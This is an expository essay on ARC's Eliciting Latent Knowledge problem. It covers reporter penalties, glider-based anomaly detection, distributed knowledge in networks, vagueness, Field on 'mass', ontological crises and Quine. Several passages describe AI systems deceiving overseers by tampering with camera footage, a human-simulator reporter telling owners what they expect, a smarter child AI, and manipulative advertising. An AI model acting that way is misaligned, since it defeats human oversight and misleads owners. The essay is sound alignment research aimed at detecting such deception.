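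The idea generalizes Christiano's earlier proposal in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, where the complexity of honest answering can be offset by how much it narrows down the possible models of a human. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up written after joint work with Christiano, identifies many problems with that proposal and ways to patch some of them.

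In the newer version, a human simulator also fits what people know about diamonds, since it reports whatever they would expect. The partial description therefore has to exclude the simulator, but ARC doesn't know whether any simple description does.

### Very large predictors with short descriptions

Another strategy would be to penalize reporters that work with many predictors, since a translator works with very few. A translator might detect a diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, a test that would be meaningless in almost any other predictor. The human simulator reads only the actions and footage, so it works with any predictor that represents them in the same way.

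This strategy also offers a reply to the length argument. If we already have the human net, a translator contains a lot of information about the predictor, so describing the predictor and the translator together might take hardly more bits than describing the predictor alone.

The breaker responds with a human simulator that makes a random spot check of the predictor before each answer and outputs nonsense if the predictor isn't the expected one. This reporter works with only one predictor, so it gets the best possible score. The only extra length comes from a stored description of the predictor, which is very short if the predictor is simple.

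A predictor can have a huge number of variables even though its rules fit on a few lines. The Game of Life has the same three rules however large the grid is, and physical laws apply equally to every atom. In its contest rules, the Alignment Research Center asks for proposals that can handle a predictor whose description is shorter than the human net's by an arbitrarily large margin. It mentions simple rules of thought that apply very widely as another way this could happen.

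ARC notes that a predictor of the real world also needs a description of the starting conditions, such as that a room is likely to contain configurations of atoms that are people, and what those people are like. This description is long even if the laws are short. ARC doubts that it helps the translator, because the human simulator describes how people answer questions just as fully and can save just as many bits on that part of the predictor. The translator would have to make up the difference by saving more bits on the rest. But ARC says the question isn't completely settled.

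This case is also in tension with the length argument. If the predictor and the human net are both short, and together they determine which translation is correct, then the translation also has a short description, which is to search for the map that fits both. Christiano and colleagues similarly say that the reporter "ought to be compressible" when the predictor is very simple. A short predictor can therefore have a very long translator only if the penalty doesn't reflect the short description, or if the two models don't determine a single correct translation.

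### Finding gliders without describing their cells

Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life*, a follow-up to the 2021 report, tries to specify "glider" without listing any cells. In its example, scientists watch Life through two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires when its cell is live, which happens on 0.1 per cent of steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001 per cent of steps, but this happens on 0.01 per cent, a hundred times as often. The scientists guess that something travels from A to B and call it a glider.

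They then train a model to predict the sensor readings. Suppose the model fills a grid with 10 per cent live cells at random, applies the rules for 1,000 steps, and outputs what the sensors would report. The scientists look for an explanation of the correlation inside the model. Treating every cell as independent doesn't explain it, because the sensors would then be independent too. A better explanation starts with a glider's five cells, which appear at each location in the starting grid with a probability of about 0.004 per cent. The path ahead of the glider is often empty, and the rules then carry it past A and, 100 steps later, past B.

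We can use this explanation as a detector by checking, the next time B fires 100 steps after A, whether the five cells appeared and the path was clear. Nobody has to recognize the five cells as a glider, which matters because the method has to work on networks too large for anyone to understand.

Other things can also produce the correlation. A small pattern called an acorn might appear between the sensors and set off both as it expands. ARC's approach requires an explanation to account for, say, 99.9 per cent of the correlation in the training data, and flags a new case if at least one explanation that meets this threshold fails to cover it. An explanation based on gliders alone meets the threshold but doesn't cover acorns, so the approach flags the acorn.

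The approach may also flag real gliders. The explanation includes how gliders usually form, so it doesn't cover a case where a rare structure called a glider gun fires a glider past both sensors. The scientists would then have a detector of unusual causes instead of the glider detector they wanted. ARC hopes to fix this by looking for the latest common cause of the two readings, which would be the glider itself rather than the events that produced it, but isn't sure this will work.

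Another problem is that almost every new case has some property X that was rare in training. If we can split the explanation into "X is false, and a glider travels from A to B" and "X is true, and a glider travels from A to B", we can drop the second part and flag any new case where X is true, whatever else it contains. ARC describes two ways to forbid such splits and thinks both are plausible.

Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies the same approach to the diamond, to try to separate cases where the predictor forecasts that it will stay in the vault from cases where it forecasts tampering. In an interview with Filan (2023), Mark Xu, who worked on both projects, discusses the hope of detecting bad behaviour this way without knowing in advance what it looks like.

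The follow-up is relevant to the length argument because the description "whatever usually makes B fire 100 steps after A" is equally short whether the object has five cells or five million. The difficulty shifts from describing the object to finding explanations, and ARC had no general method for finding them in a trained network.

The approach also changes which objects count as instances of a concept. An appendix to the post discusses how an AI system that models physics in detail might identify a strawberry. A strawberry's shape, colour, seeds and flavour usually occur together because strawberries share an ancestry. If a machine copied a strawberry atom by atom, these features would occur together because of the machine, so the method would not count the copy as a strawberry. The appendix says this first seemed like a bug but now seems exactly right, and it abandons the idea of looking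 for "a particular configuration of atoms". By contrast, the direct translator in the 2021 example would count a perfect copy of a glider as a glider, because it checks only the pattern of cells.

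## Knowledge spread across a whole computation

A translator may also be slow because it has to read much of the predictor before it can answer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) requires proposals in its contest to handle an extreme version of this problem, in which the predictor's Bayes net is arbitrarily large and individual human variables depend on a constant fraction of it. If that fraction is 1 per cent, a human variable depends on 10 billion variables when the predictor has a trillion, and on 100 billion when it has 10 trillion. ARC concludes that direct translation takes an arbitrarily large amount of computation.

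### Majority, search and parity

The size of the dependence isn't enough to support this conclusion. One variable depends on another if changing the second would sometimes change the first, so a translator can often find the right answer without reading everything the answer depends on.

Suppose, as an illustration, that the predictor has 10 trillion variables, each of them on or off, and 60 per cent are on. The answer to the owner's question is "yes" if most of the variables are on, so every variable counts equally. A translator that reads 1,000 of them at random will find about 600 on. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a sample of n variables understates the true share by ε or more is at most

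e^(−2nε²)

With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the chance of finding 500 or fewer variables on is at most e⁻²⁰, or about 2 in a billion. The total number of variables doesn't appear in the formula, so 1,000 readings would be enough for a predictor of any size. If the vote is close, with only 50.001 per cent of the variables on, the same guarantee requires 100 billion readings, which is still only 1 per cent of this predictor's variables.

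Sampling works badly when the question is about one small thing. Suppose the predictor records what is at each of a million points in a building, and the owner asks whether there is a diamond inside. If the diamond occupies a single point, 1,000 random readings have a 0.1 per cent chance of including it. To answer "no" with confidence, the translator has to check every point, unless the predictor also keeps a summary of where any diamonds are.

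Parity, which is whether the number of "on" variables is odd or even, is worse still. If each variable independently has a 50 per cent chance of being on, a translator that has read all but one can do no better than chance at guessing the parity, because the last variable is equally likely to make the total odd or even. If the chance is 60 per cent, a translator with one variable left to read can guess correctly 60 per cent of the time, but with ten left, its best guess is right 50.000005 per cent of the time.

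Yet even parity takes only one pass through the variables and one bit of memory, which may be little next to the work of computing them. The passes would add up if the owner asked thousands of questions that each needed a separate one. For a single answer to take much more computation than the predictor itself, the breaker needs a function that is hard to compute even after reading every variable, as in the example of the secret primes. A function can depend on every variable without being hard in this way.

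### Competing with a reporter whose cost is fixed

Training can select the wrong reporter even when the correct reporter's running time grows only in proportion to the predictor's size. If the training questions require only easy inference, the human simulator's running time stays fixed, so a penalty on running time favours the human simulator once the predictor is large enough.

Christiano and colleagues work through this for the Game of Life. Their translator matches every cell in an object's pattern, so its work grows in proportion to the number of cells. ARC assumes that the blocks the observers count get coarser as the objects get bigger, so the work of checking whether a history of objects fits the counts grows more slowly than the translator's.

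But the translator might not need to match every cell. If a 1,000 by 1,000 region differs from the pattern in at least 1 per cent of its cells, a check of 1,000 random cells will miss all the differences only about 4 times in 100,000. The check is unreliable when only a few cells differ, and even one changed cell can alter everything that follows in Life. When that happens, though, the differences spread, so a translator could often find them by sampling a later step.

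Christiano and colleagues also suggest using the order in which the predictor computes things, since it produces the forecast footage last. A human simulator needs that footage, while a direct translator can read the variables for the diamond as soon as the predictor has computed them. So the reporter could choose which variables to read, and the penalty could include all the computation used to produce them, plus the reporter's own. Otherwise, a reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the whole calculation itself.

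Suppose a robber steals the diamond and hides the theft behind a fake screen, which rips long afterwards. The translator can answer that the diamond is gone once the predictor reaches the theft, but the human simulator has to wait until the predictor reaches the rip, because the rip determines what a viewer will believe.

The breaker responds with a case where the viewer's belief is settled before the diamond's fate. A robber first tampers with the camera so well that no viewer will ever notice anything wrong, then tries to steal the diamond. Just after the tampering, the predictor hasn't computed whether the theft will happen, but it has enough information to determine that viewers will believe the diamond is safe. A bad reporter could stop as soon as it finds an argument that either the diamond is safe or people will believe it is. This reporter never answers later than an honest one and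 sometimes answers sooner. If the shortcut ever saves time on the training questions, training can select it. It saves the most time when each further variable takes a lot of computation, so a very large predictor makes the problem worse.

### Other ways for a fact to be spread out

So far, "spread" has meant that an answer depends on many variables. The word also covers several other situations, in which a translator has to do very different work.

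A fact can be spread evenly across thousands of neurons, each only weakly correlated with it, and still be trivial to translate. Suppose a fact has the value 1 if there is a screen in front of the camera and −1 if there isn't. Each of 10,000 activations equals 0.05 times this value plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of one activation is right about 52 per cent of the time. The sum of all 10,000 is 500 or −500 plus noise with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is wrong only about 3 times in 10 million. A linear probe can compute this sum with one addition per neuron.

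A network might instead hold many copies of a fact. This makes translation easier, since a translator needs to read only one copy, but it makes it harder to test what the network uses. If researchers switch off one copy and the forecast stays the same, they may wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use that copy. To apply ARC's test of whether a feature helps cause a good forecast, they would have to treat the copies as a group.

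A fact can also be implicit in a procedure without being written anywhere in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* quotes a widely cited example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's review of Jerry Fodor's book *The Language of Thought*. The designer of a chess program criticized a rival program by saying "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The description is useful because an opponent can count on chasing the queen around the board, but nothing in the program stands for "I should get my queen out early".

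Suppose a chess program looks a few moves ahead and scores each position by how many squares its pieces can reach. A queen in the middle of an empty board can reach 27 squares, while a knight can reach 8. The queen can't move at all at the start of the game, so bringing it out raises the score, and the program tends to do this early. This tendency results from the scoring rule, the way a queen moves and the starting position, and no variable records it. Similarly, the three rules of the Game of Life don't mention gliders, but a predictor that applies them will forecast that gliders travel diagonally. Someone who wanted to learn this from the predictor would have to run it and look at what happens.

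Other facts follow from what a model represents, but the model hasn't derived them. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example that 13,652 divided by 4 is 3,413. In a sense, its author had always believed this, though he had never thought about it. Deriving it takes a few seconds. A program that represents the rules of chess also has all the information needed to determine whether White can force a win, but no existing computer could do so by checking every line of play. The entry mentions a proposal to define such unstated beliefs as whatever follows from the stated ones by appropriate inferences. For ELK, "appropriate" would have to include a limit on computation, or a model would count as knowing every consequence of what it represents.

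Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes *occurrent* attitudes, which are active at a given time, from *dispositional* ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. He suggests that a neural network would encode occurrent attitudes in its activations and dispositional ones in its weights, which stay fixed after training. If so, a reporter that reads only the activations for the current input could miss a fact that the network would use on a different input.

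### Whether a model knows what no part of it represents

Fodor answers Dennett by separating the rules a system follows from the representations those rules operate on. The chess program explicitly represents the positions of the pieces. It never consults a rule about getting the queen out early, so on Fodor's account it doesn't need to represent one. His slogan, "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation", requires an explicit representation only when a belief acts as a cause in a process of thought.

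This reply doesn't fully answer Dennett, who argued that the program acts on the belief about its queen and isn't merely disposed to form it. Both sides also rely on a disputed distinction between explicit and implicit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis* cite work by David Kirsh that argues against the standard version of that distinction.

Fodor's slogan resembles ARC's criterion that some feature must track the fact and help cause the model's low loss. But ARC's feature doesn't have to be a symbol or a sentence, so the absence of an obvious representation doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

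We can test this on the plan that puts a screen in front of the camera, which removes the faint flicker of the room's lamps from the footage. Suppose the predictor divides the footage into a million patches and has a separate variable for whether each patch will flicker. No variable stands for the screen. When there is a screen, 60 per cent of the variables have the value "no flicker", and when there isn't, 5 per cent do. (Some patches are too dark to flicker visibly.)

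The share of patches without flicker is a feature in ARC's broad sense. It correlates with the screen, and the forecast scores well because of it. Without the screen, the same forecast would be wrong for about 550,000 patches. So by ARC's criteria, there is a good case that the predictor knows about the screen, even though no single part of the predictor represents it. A translator can find out about the screen by sampling. But if new lamps would also remove the flicker, and the predictor forecasts the same footage in both cases, it doesn't need to distinguish them. The patches then support only the answer that something has removed the flicker.

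Suppose the owner asks whether the number of patches without flicker is odd. The predictor's variables determine the answer, but changing a single patch would reverse it and spoil only one forecast in a million. ARC's criteria require the loss to depend heavily on the fact, and here it barely does, so the breaker would have difficulty arguing that the predictor knew the answer.

The breaker could make the footage depend on the parity, for example with a circuit that counts the dark patches and opens a door on camera if the total is odd. But the predictor would then have to compute the parity to predict whether the door opens, and a translator could read the result from that step.

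A convincing version of the constant-fraction case therefore needs a fact that greatly affects the loss, even though the predictor never combines the evidence for it in one place. Sampling must also fail to recover the fact. The search for a diamond comes close, since the diamond could affect the footage greatly while occupying few of the predictor's variables, but one pass through the variables is enough to find it. ARC hasn't shown that a harder case exists, though nobody has ruled one out.

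Chalmers's account of representation also suits the patches better than Fodor's sentences do, because it includes maps. A mouse's internal map of its surroundings, for example, can be right or wrong about where things are without containing any sentences. But Chalmers also warns that finding the active concepts isn't enough to establish what a system represents. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Similarly, if a reporter finds active features for "diamond" and "stolen", that doesn't show whether the predictor is predicting a theft, predicting that there won't be one, or only computing what would follow from one.

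### Evidence from trained networks

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of language models that answer short arithmetic problems. They found a small share of neurons that each respond to a simple numerical pattern, such as one of the numbers falling in a certain range, and raise the probability of the matching answers. For 41 + 27, one such neuron might favour answers in the sixties and another answers that end in 8. Together, these neurons explained most of the models' accuracy, and the team found no single procedure like the one children learn at school.

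It would be difficult to explain in a sentence how the model adds, but the sum is easy to read off because the neurons' contributions combine in the output. The study therefore supports the claim that explanations of networks can be long more than the claim that direct translation is slow.

An earlier attempt to explain factual recall had a similar outcome. In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, recalls which sport a named athlete plays. They found that the early layers combine the parts of the name and look up the sport, which a linear probe can then read. They couldn't explain how the individual neurons carry out the lookup. They suggested that there may be no meaningful intermediate steps to find, because memorizing unrelated facts doesn't require any. For ELK, it would be enough to read the sport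 without explaining the lookup.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic explained more in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (October 2025), which studies how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track how many characters are already on the line, although it receives the text in chunks of different lengths. Several components each supply part of the count. The model represents the total as a position along a curve in a few dimensions, and compares it with a similar curve for the line width. A reporter could read the count with little computation if it was built to fit the shape of the curve, but would read it poorly if it treated the count as a single number growing in one direction.

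The strongest evidence that a network's knowledge can be tangled comes from much smaller networks. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that draw the same image, such as a skull. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Others were trained by gradient descent to reproduce the finished images. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder skull network could open or close the mouth and leave the rest of the skull intact, while changing one in the network trained by gradient descent tended to distort several parts of the image at once. Kumar, Clune and colleagues call this tangled structure a *fractured entangled representation* and suggest that large models may have it too.

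The comparison shows that two networks can produce the same output and differ greatly in how easily people can find familiar parts inside them. But each network takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour in one fixed image. Neither has to track a changing situation, so the experiment doesn't show whether a fact that a predictor's forecasts depend on, such as a theft, would also be hard to find in a fractured predictor.

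## Questions with no definite answer in human concepts

Most of the questions so far have had a right answer that was hard to get out of the predictor, but some questions have no right answer. Such a question may contain vague words, assume something false, or use one word for two things that a better theory separates.

### Blurred boundaries

Suppose somebody replaces the parts of a chair one at a time. It is still the same chair after the first replacement, and many people would call it a different chair after the last. No single step in between turns it into a different chair, and a complete record of which atoms moved and when wouldn't reveal one. *Vagueness, Language, and Ontology* points out that most terms have borderline cases like this, and gives the example of how many grains of sand make a heap.

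Some philosophers think vague questions have answers that nobody can know. Applied to the chair, Timothy Williamson's argument is that either it is the same chair or it isn't, and there is a fact in either case. Hartry Field, in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, calls this position "beyond belief". He replies that science needs to distinguish facts that nobody can find out, such as some details of the inside of a black hole, from questions where there is nothing to find out. Whether a moderately rich person counts as rich seems to be a question of the second kind.

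ELK doesn't depend on whether such a question has an unknowable answer or no answer at all. If the answer exists but nobody can know it, then it isn't part of the predictor's knowledge either, and a reporter that gives an odd answer isn't leaving out any of that knowledge.

### False assumptions

Suppose the owner believes that miasma causes flu and asks for the miasma count at a party where ten people caught it. "Zero" is literally true, but the owner would conclude that the air was safe. A higher number would be a better warning, but it would be a count of a substance that doesn't exist.

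Christiano and colleagues consider the easier question of whether miasma was present. They want the answer to be "yes" if miasma is the only way people explain why ten guests fell ill together, because something real causes such clusters and people can often recognize them. They want the answer to be "no" if a bioterrorist found the guest list and poisoned everyone on it, because the poisoning only happens to produce the same pattern. But they wouldn't accept any case about miasma as a convincing counterexample, because the human model of miasma is too thin to support unambiguous statements. They regard the choice of a correct answer as a philosophical problem.

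Their suggestion amounts to treating "miasma" as a name for whatever usually causes the clusters. This doesn't settle whether to count the viruses in each litre of air or the infectious guests. One very infectious guest in a small room might produce more viruses per litre than three infectious guests in a large hall, even though the hall has more infectious guests.

### Concepts that split

"Mass" is a harder case, because people used the word successfully for centuries. In Newton's physics a body has one mass. Einstein's theory has two quantities that could go by that name. A body's *rest mass*, m₀, is the same at every speed. Its *relativistic mass* is its momentum divided by its velocity, and it grows with speed:

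relativistic mass = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light. At 60 per cent of the speed of light, the square root is 0.8, so a body with a rest mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms. At everyday speeds the two masses are almost exactly equal, so Newtonians had no reason to distinguish them.

In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), Field asked whether the Newtonians' word "mass" stood for relativistic mass, which increases with speed, or rest mass, which doesn't. Newtonians held that momentum is mass times velocity and that a body's mass doesn't depend on its speed. The first claim is true only of relativistic mass, and the second only of rest mass. Neither claim was clearly more central to how they used the word, so their usage doesn't settle which quantity it stood for. It is also implausible that the word stood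 for nothing, because then no Newtonian ever said anything true about mass.

Field concluded that the word *partially denoted* both quantities. A sentence that uses the word is true if it is true on both readings and false if it is false on both. Otherwise, it has no determinate truth value.

| Newtonian sentence | If "mass" is rest mass | If "mass" is relativistic mass | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
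| The sun has more mass than the earth | True | True | True |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | False | True | Indeterminate |
| A body's mass is the same at every speed | True | False | Indeterminate |
| Force is mass times acceleration | False | False | False |

The last row may be surprising. When a force acts along a body's direction of motion, Physics Forums gives its size as m₀γ³a, where m₀ is the rest mass, a is the acceleration and γ is 1/√(1 − v²/c²). At 60 per cent of the speed of light, γ³ is about 1.95, so the force is about 1.95m₀a. Multiplying the acceleration by "mass" doesn't give that result under either reading of the word.

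Joining the two indeterminate sentences with "and" also produces a sentence that is false on either reading. A reporter that judged each one separately, choosing whichever reading made it true, would agree to both and so describe a world that relativity rules out. It has to keep to one reading across all its answers or tell the owner that the word is ambiguous.

*Meaning spaces* includes a passage from the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, who took a stronger view. He held that Newtonian and Einsteinian mass are different concepts with the same name, and that they refer to things that are by no means identical. If so, a reporter with Einstein's physics might have no way to translate a Newtonian's question about mass. Field's account seems better here, because it explains why such a reporter could still say that the sun has more mass than the earth. Physicists still argue about whether to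 use relativistic mass at all, and Petkov's *On Relativistic Mass* disputes a common translation of a letter in which Einstein seems to reject it. But how physicists should use the word "mass" today doesn't determine what Newtonians meant by it.

"Heavier than" is an earlier example of a concept that turned out to combine two, since nobody before Newton distinguished mass from weight. A 12-kilogram rock on the moon weighs as much as a 2-kilogram rock on earth. It has more mass than a 5-kilogram rock on earth but less weight, so there is no fact about which is heavier in the older sense. A 60-kilogram rock on the moon is heavier than the 5-kilogram rock by either measure.

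Field adds that future physicists may find distinctions that we miss. A very capable predictor might already use some of them. People could then ask it a question that seems as clear to them as a question about mass seemed to Newton, and have no way of knowing that the question had two readings.

### Goals that outlive their world model

An agent with a goal can't leave an indeterminate question open, because it has to act. Its goal might be a *utility function*, which gives a number to each state in its model of the world. If the agent replaces that model, the function may not apply to anything in the new one. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. In one of his examples, an agent has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. Atoms aren't clearly defined objects in quantum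 physics, and the agent's new model might not include them.

The agent could avoid the crisis if its goal referred only to its sensor readings, because those stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because people care about changes in the world, and an agent with such a goal might manipulate its readings.

He proposes instead to map each new state s to the old states t, using probabilities φ(t|s) where the match isn't exact, and to carry the utilities over:

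new utility of s = sum of φ(t|s) × old utility of t, over all old states t

A second map goes from the old states to the new ones. A search program then looks for the pair of maps that lets each model best reproduce the other's behaviour and sensor readings.

He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a four-cell corridor. The agent can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best result from ten runs matched the two ends with the old ends, the second cell with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It matched the middle cell with the old second cell with probability 0.503 and with the old third with probability 0.496. Only the right end got a utility of 1, so the agent should go there, as most people would expect.

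The question "which of the old cells is the middle one?" has no definite answer. This goal doesn't depend on the answer, but some others would. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old third cell, the same map would give the fourth cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell a utility of 0.496.

That 0.496 is also misleading as a probability. A 50 per cent chance usually means that there is a fact still to be found out, but no measurement could show that the middle cell is really the old third one. A reporter that can express doubt only through probabilities would make a question with no definite answer look like one whose answer is unknown.

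De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. A more serious problem for ELK, which Christiano and colleagues note, is that the method favours maps that reproduce human mistakes, as does the test that compares the two nets' predictions. It therefore matches a state with tampered sensors to the state that people think they see.

### Asking why things look the way they do

A map judged only by how well the two models fit can't distinguish a safe diamond from a convincing picture of one. The two have different causes, though, and ARC's treatment of borderline cases relies on this difference. When people in forecast footage look safe, Christiano and colleagues want to know the causal history that produced the footage. In the expected history, the AI system met people's needs, they went on with their lives, and working sensors recorded them. But the camera might be pointing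 at a moving picture, the people might be automata or actors, or tiny computers might be controlling their neurons. In each of these alternatives, the footage looks normal only because someone worked to make it look normal.

They apply this to an AI system that models the world as constantly changing fields. Someone asks it whether a chair is the same one she was sitting on a minute ago. Normally it should say "yes", even if its own model contains no lasting objects, because being the same chair explains why the chair at 7:06 looks like the chair at 7:05. If someone secretly swapped the chair for a matching one, the explanation that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it would be plainly wrong. If someone replaced the whole chair in tiny pieces during that minute, it is less clear whether it is still the same chair, but that explanation is just as wrong.

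A scratch shows why the second question is easier. If nobody touches the chair, a scratch made at 7:04 will still be there at 7:06. If someone replaces the scratched piece, the scratch will be there only if they copied it onto the new one. So the chair's appearance depends on different things in the two histories, wherever we draw the line between the same chair and a new one.

The question "why does it look like that?" can have borderline cases too. For example, it is unclear whether tightening one screw counts as something happening to the chair. But the approach replaces a question that is vague in the case at hand with one that usually has a clear answer.

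Suppose the owner asks an AI system to make a strawberry from scratch. Nobody has specified which arrangements of atoms count as strawberries, so "is that really a strawberry?" may have no definite answer. The owner can instead ask for a strawberry that someone picked from a strawberry plant. If it is unclear what counts as a strawberry plant, the owner can ask for one that grew from the seed of an earlier plant, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI system did anything unusual. A strawberry made from scratch has no such history, and the reporter might only be able to say that something beyond the owner's understanding happened. That would be enough, because ARC doesn't require the reporter to explain an unusual history, only to avoid presenting it as the normal one.

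The last border case shows what this approach can't detect. Suppose tiny machines have filled Bob's brain. When Alice asks him for a random number between 1 and 10, the machines influence a neuron so that he says "7". ARC would accept a reporter that put this down to chance, because people have no further explanation of why someone picks 7. Alice then asks for the capital of France. If a machine has replaced the part of Bob's brain that remembers such things, and works out the answer "Paris" itself, it would be plainly wrong to say that he answered "Paris" because he learned it at school. People do have an explanation of how someone knows a capital city, and in this case it is false. The machines could be equally sinister in both cases, but ARC's approach only guards against errors in explanations that people already have.

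### A definite question that still gets a wrong answer

*Is ELK enough?* describes a lazy predictor that stops tracking the diamond once a plan has permanently tampered with the camera. This case involves none of the problems above, since the diamond is either in the vault or not. The plan feeds the sensors whatever they would have shown if the AI system had done nothing, and the predictor reuses its variable for the real diamond to track the one in this false footage. The essay says a direct translator would therefore answer "yes" even after a theft.

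Take two plans that involve tampering, one in which the diamond stays in the vault and one in which a thief takes it an hour after the tampering starts. If the predictor stops tracking the diamond when the tampering starts, its state could be the same under both plans. A translator that reads only this state must then give the same answer for both, so it cannot be right about both. A predictor that tracked the real diamond separately would allow a correct answer to the same question, so the answer is missing because of what the predictor tracks.

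The confident "yes" comes from the translator. Before the tampering, the variable stands equally well for the diamond and for what the camera shows, because the two vary together, as mass and weight do on the surface of the earth. The tampering separates them, and after that the variable stands only for the footage. If a variable has to be translated by what it corresponds to in the world, as ARC intends, then reading this one as the real diamond is a mistranslation. A correct translator would check for tampering first and report that the answer can't be determined from the predictor.

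The owner could ask about the tampering instead, which the predictor still has to represent, though nothing is wrong with the original question. The concern in the essay is that the owner may have to keep replacing questions in this way, with no natural stopping point. In its second example, the plan builds a "child AI" that is smarter than the predictor. The predictor can't predict what the child AI will do, only that the sensors will show the same footage whatever it does, much as a weak chess player can't predict Magnus Carlsen's moves but can predict losing to him. Such a predictor may not represent whether tampering happens at all. The owner would then have to ask whether the plan builds a system that could tamper with the sensors, and a third example might need yet another question.

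ARC's question about causes could cover both examples. The footage usually shows a diamond because there is one in front of a working camera, but the predictor's forecast doesn't rest on that reason in either example. So the owner wouldn't need to think of tampering or child AIs in advance, as long as the predictor still represents why it predicts this footage.

In the comments on *Is ELK enough?*, one commenter objects that the system can't use information it doesn't have to carry out a betrayal. The author replies that the *planner*, the part that chooses the actions, might have information that the predictor lacks, but agrees that the examples wouldn't apply if the reporter could also read the planner. Reading the planner helps if it is a trained network with information of its own. If the planner just tries every sequence of actions and keeps the one with the best score, as another commenter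 suggests it might, it contains no further information to read.

### What ARC gives up

ARC sets indefinite questions aside, so it can no longer ask directly whether a future is good. Deciding whether an alien form of life matters morally, for example, may require concepts that nobody has yet. ARC also loses protection against subtle manipulation. Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible. Five years after seeing it, a viewer decides to devote her life to making paperclips. She never sees anything wrong, and a reporter limited to human concepts can't distinguish random noise from a clever plan that works for reasons she doesn't understand.

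They reply that safety may require answering only the questions that have definite answers. If AI systems keep people safe and give them time to become wiser, people can leave the hard questions to their future selves. As long as things are going well, it should also be clear whether people are safe, because if it is unclear whether they are alive or healthy, something has already gone wrong.

They sketch how this could guide an AI system's choices. A person compares the possible versions of herself that might exist tomorrow, using ordinary questions such as whether each has eaten, and picks the one whose judgment she most trusts. The AI system predicts whom that version would pick, and so on down a long chain. It then chooses the action that the last person in the chain would like best. Nobody in the chain has to judge the distant future until they can understand it.

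The chain would still go wrong if the advertisement changed one of its members. To deal with this, ARC relies on successful manipulation being rare unless someone aims for it. Suppose the viewer would have been equally happy to see any of a thousand advertisements, and only one of them leads to a life of making paperclips. The AI system can then discount that outcome as atypical without knowing how the advertisement works.

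But a rare outcome isn't always bad. Christiano and colleagues point out that people may stay sane only in air much like the air they evolved in. Most gas mixtures that seem harmless at first could then slowly drive people mad. They would add a preference for conditions close to those people are adapted to. They don't know whether an AI system could answer the necessary questions about what would have happened otherwise, and they present the whole scheme as a rough best guess.

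The claim that unclear cases appear only after something has gone wrong is also too strong. Doctors already face patients whose brains have stopped working while machines keep their hearts beating, and people disagree about whether these patients are alive. Someone might one day want to replace failing neurons with artificial ones, a few at a time, as in the case of the chair. A system that treated every unclear case as a disaster would prevent this even if the person wanted it. ARC could reply that such decisions can wait for wiser people. That is reasonable for most such decisions, but not for a patient whose neurons are failing now.

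## Indeterminacy of translation and radical interpretation

A question can be clearly worded and still have no unique translation, as with the two coins in the sealed box. Quine argued that translation between human languages leaves such choices open almost everywhere. If the same is true of a predictor's internal state, a reporter may have several translations to choose from and nothing that makes one of them correct.

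### The field linguist

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) uses the term *radical translation* for the task of translating a language that no outsider has ever learned. In his example, a rabbit runs past, a speaker of the language says "Gavagai", and a linguist writes down "rabbit" as a first guess.

To test the guess, the linguist has to ask "Gavagai?" in many situations and note whether people agree. That requires knowing their words for "yes" and "no". If people always answer "evet" or "yok", the linguist can repeat what they say back to them. People usually agree with what they have just said, so the more common reply is probably "yes".

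These tests give the *stimulus meaning* of "Gavagai", the sensory stimulations that would prompt a speaker to agree and those that would prompt disagreement. Quine defines it in terms of stimulations because a fake rabbit could produce the same stimulation as a real one. A linguist who matches only stimulus meanings is therefore in the same position as someone who has only the vault's footage.

Suppose "Gavagai" has the same stimulus meaning as "There's a rabbit". The word might still apply to undetached parts of rabbits, or to brief stages in a rabbit's life, since these are present whenever a rabbit is. The linguist could point to an ear and then a foot and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A "yes" would suggest that the word applies to whole rabbits, but this depends on how the linguist translates the word for "same". If that word means "belongs to the same rabbit as", people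 talking about rabbit parts will also say "yes".

### Three claims about translation

The rabbit example supports a claim about words that philosophers call the *inscrutability of reference*. All the evidence about what a word applies to comes from how people respond to whole sentences. A linguist who translates a word as "rabbit part" instead of "rabbit" can fit the same evidence by changing the translation of "same", the plural and a few other expressions.

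Quine's *indeterminacy of translation* is a stronger claim, about whole sentences. "Gavagai" is easy to translate because the sight of a rabbit prompts people to agree with it. Nothing in view would prompt anyone to agree with "neutrinos lack mass", so a linguist can translate sentences like that only by guessing which words of the two languages correspond. Quine argues that two linguists could make different guesses that both fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, yet produce conflicting translations. One linguist might even translate a sentence as something true and the other as something false, provided no stimulation would prompt people to agree with either translation.

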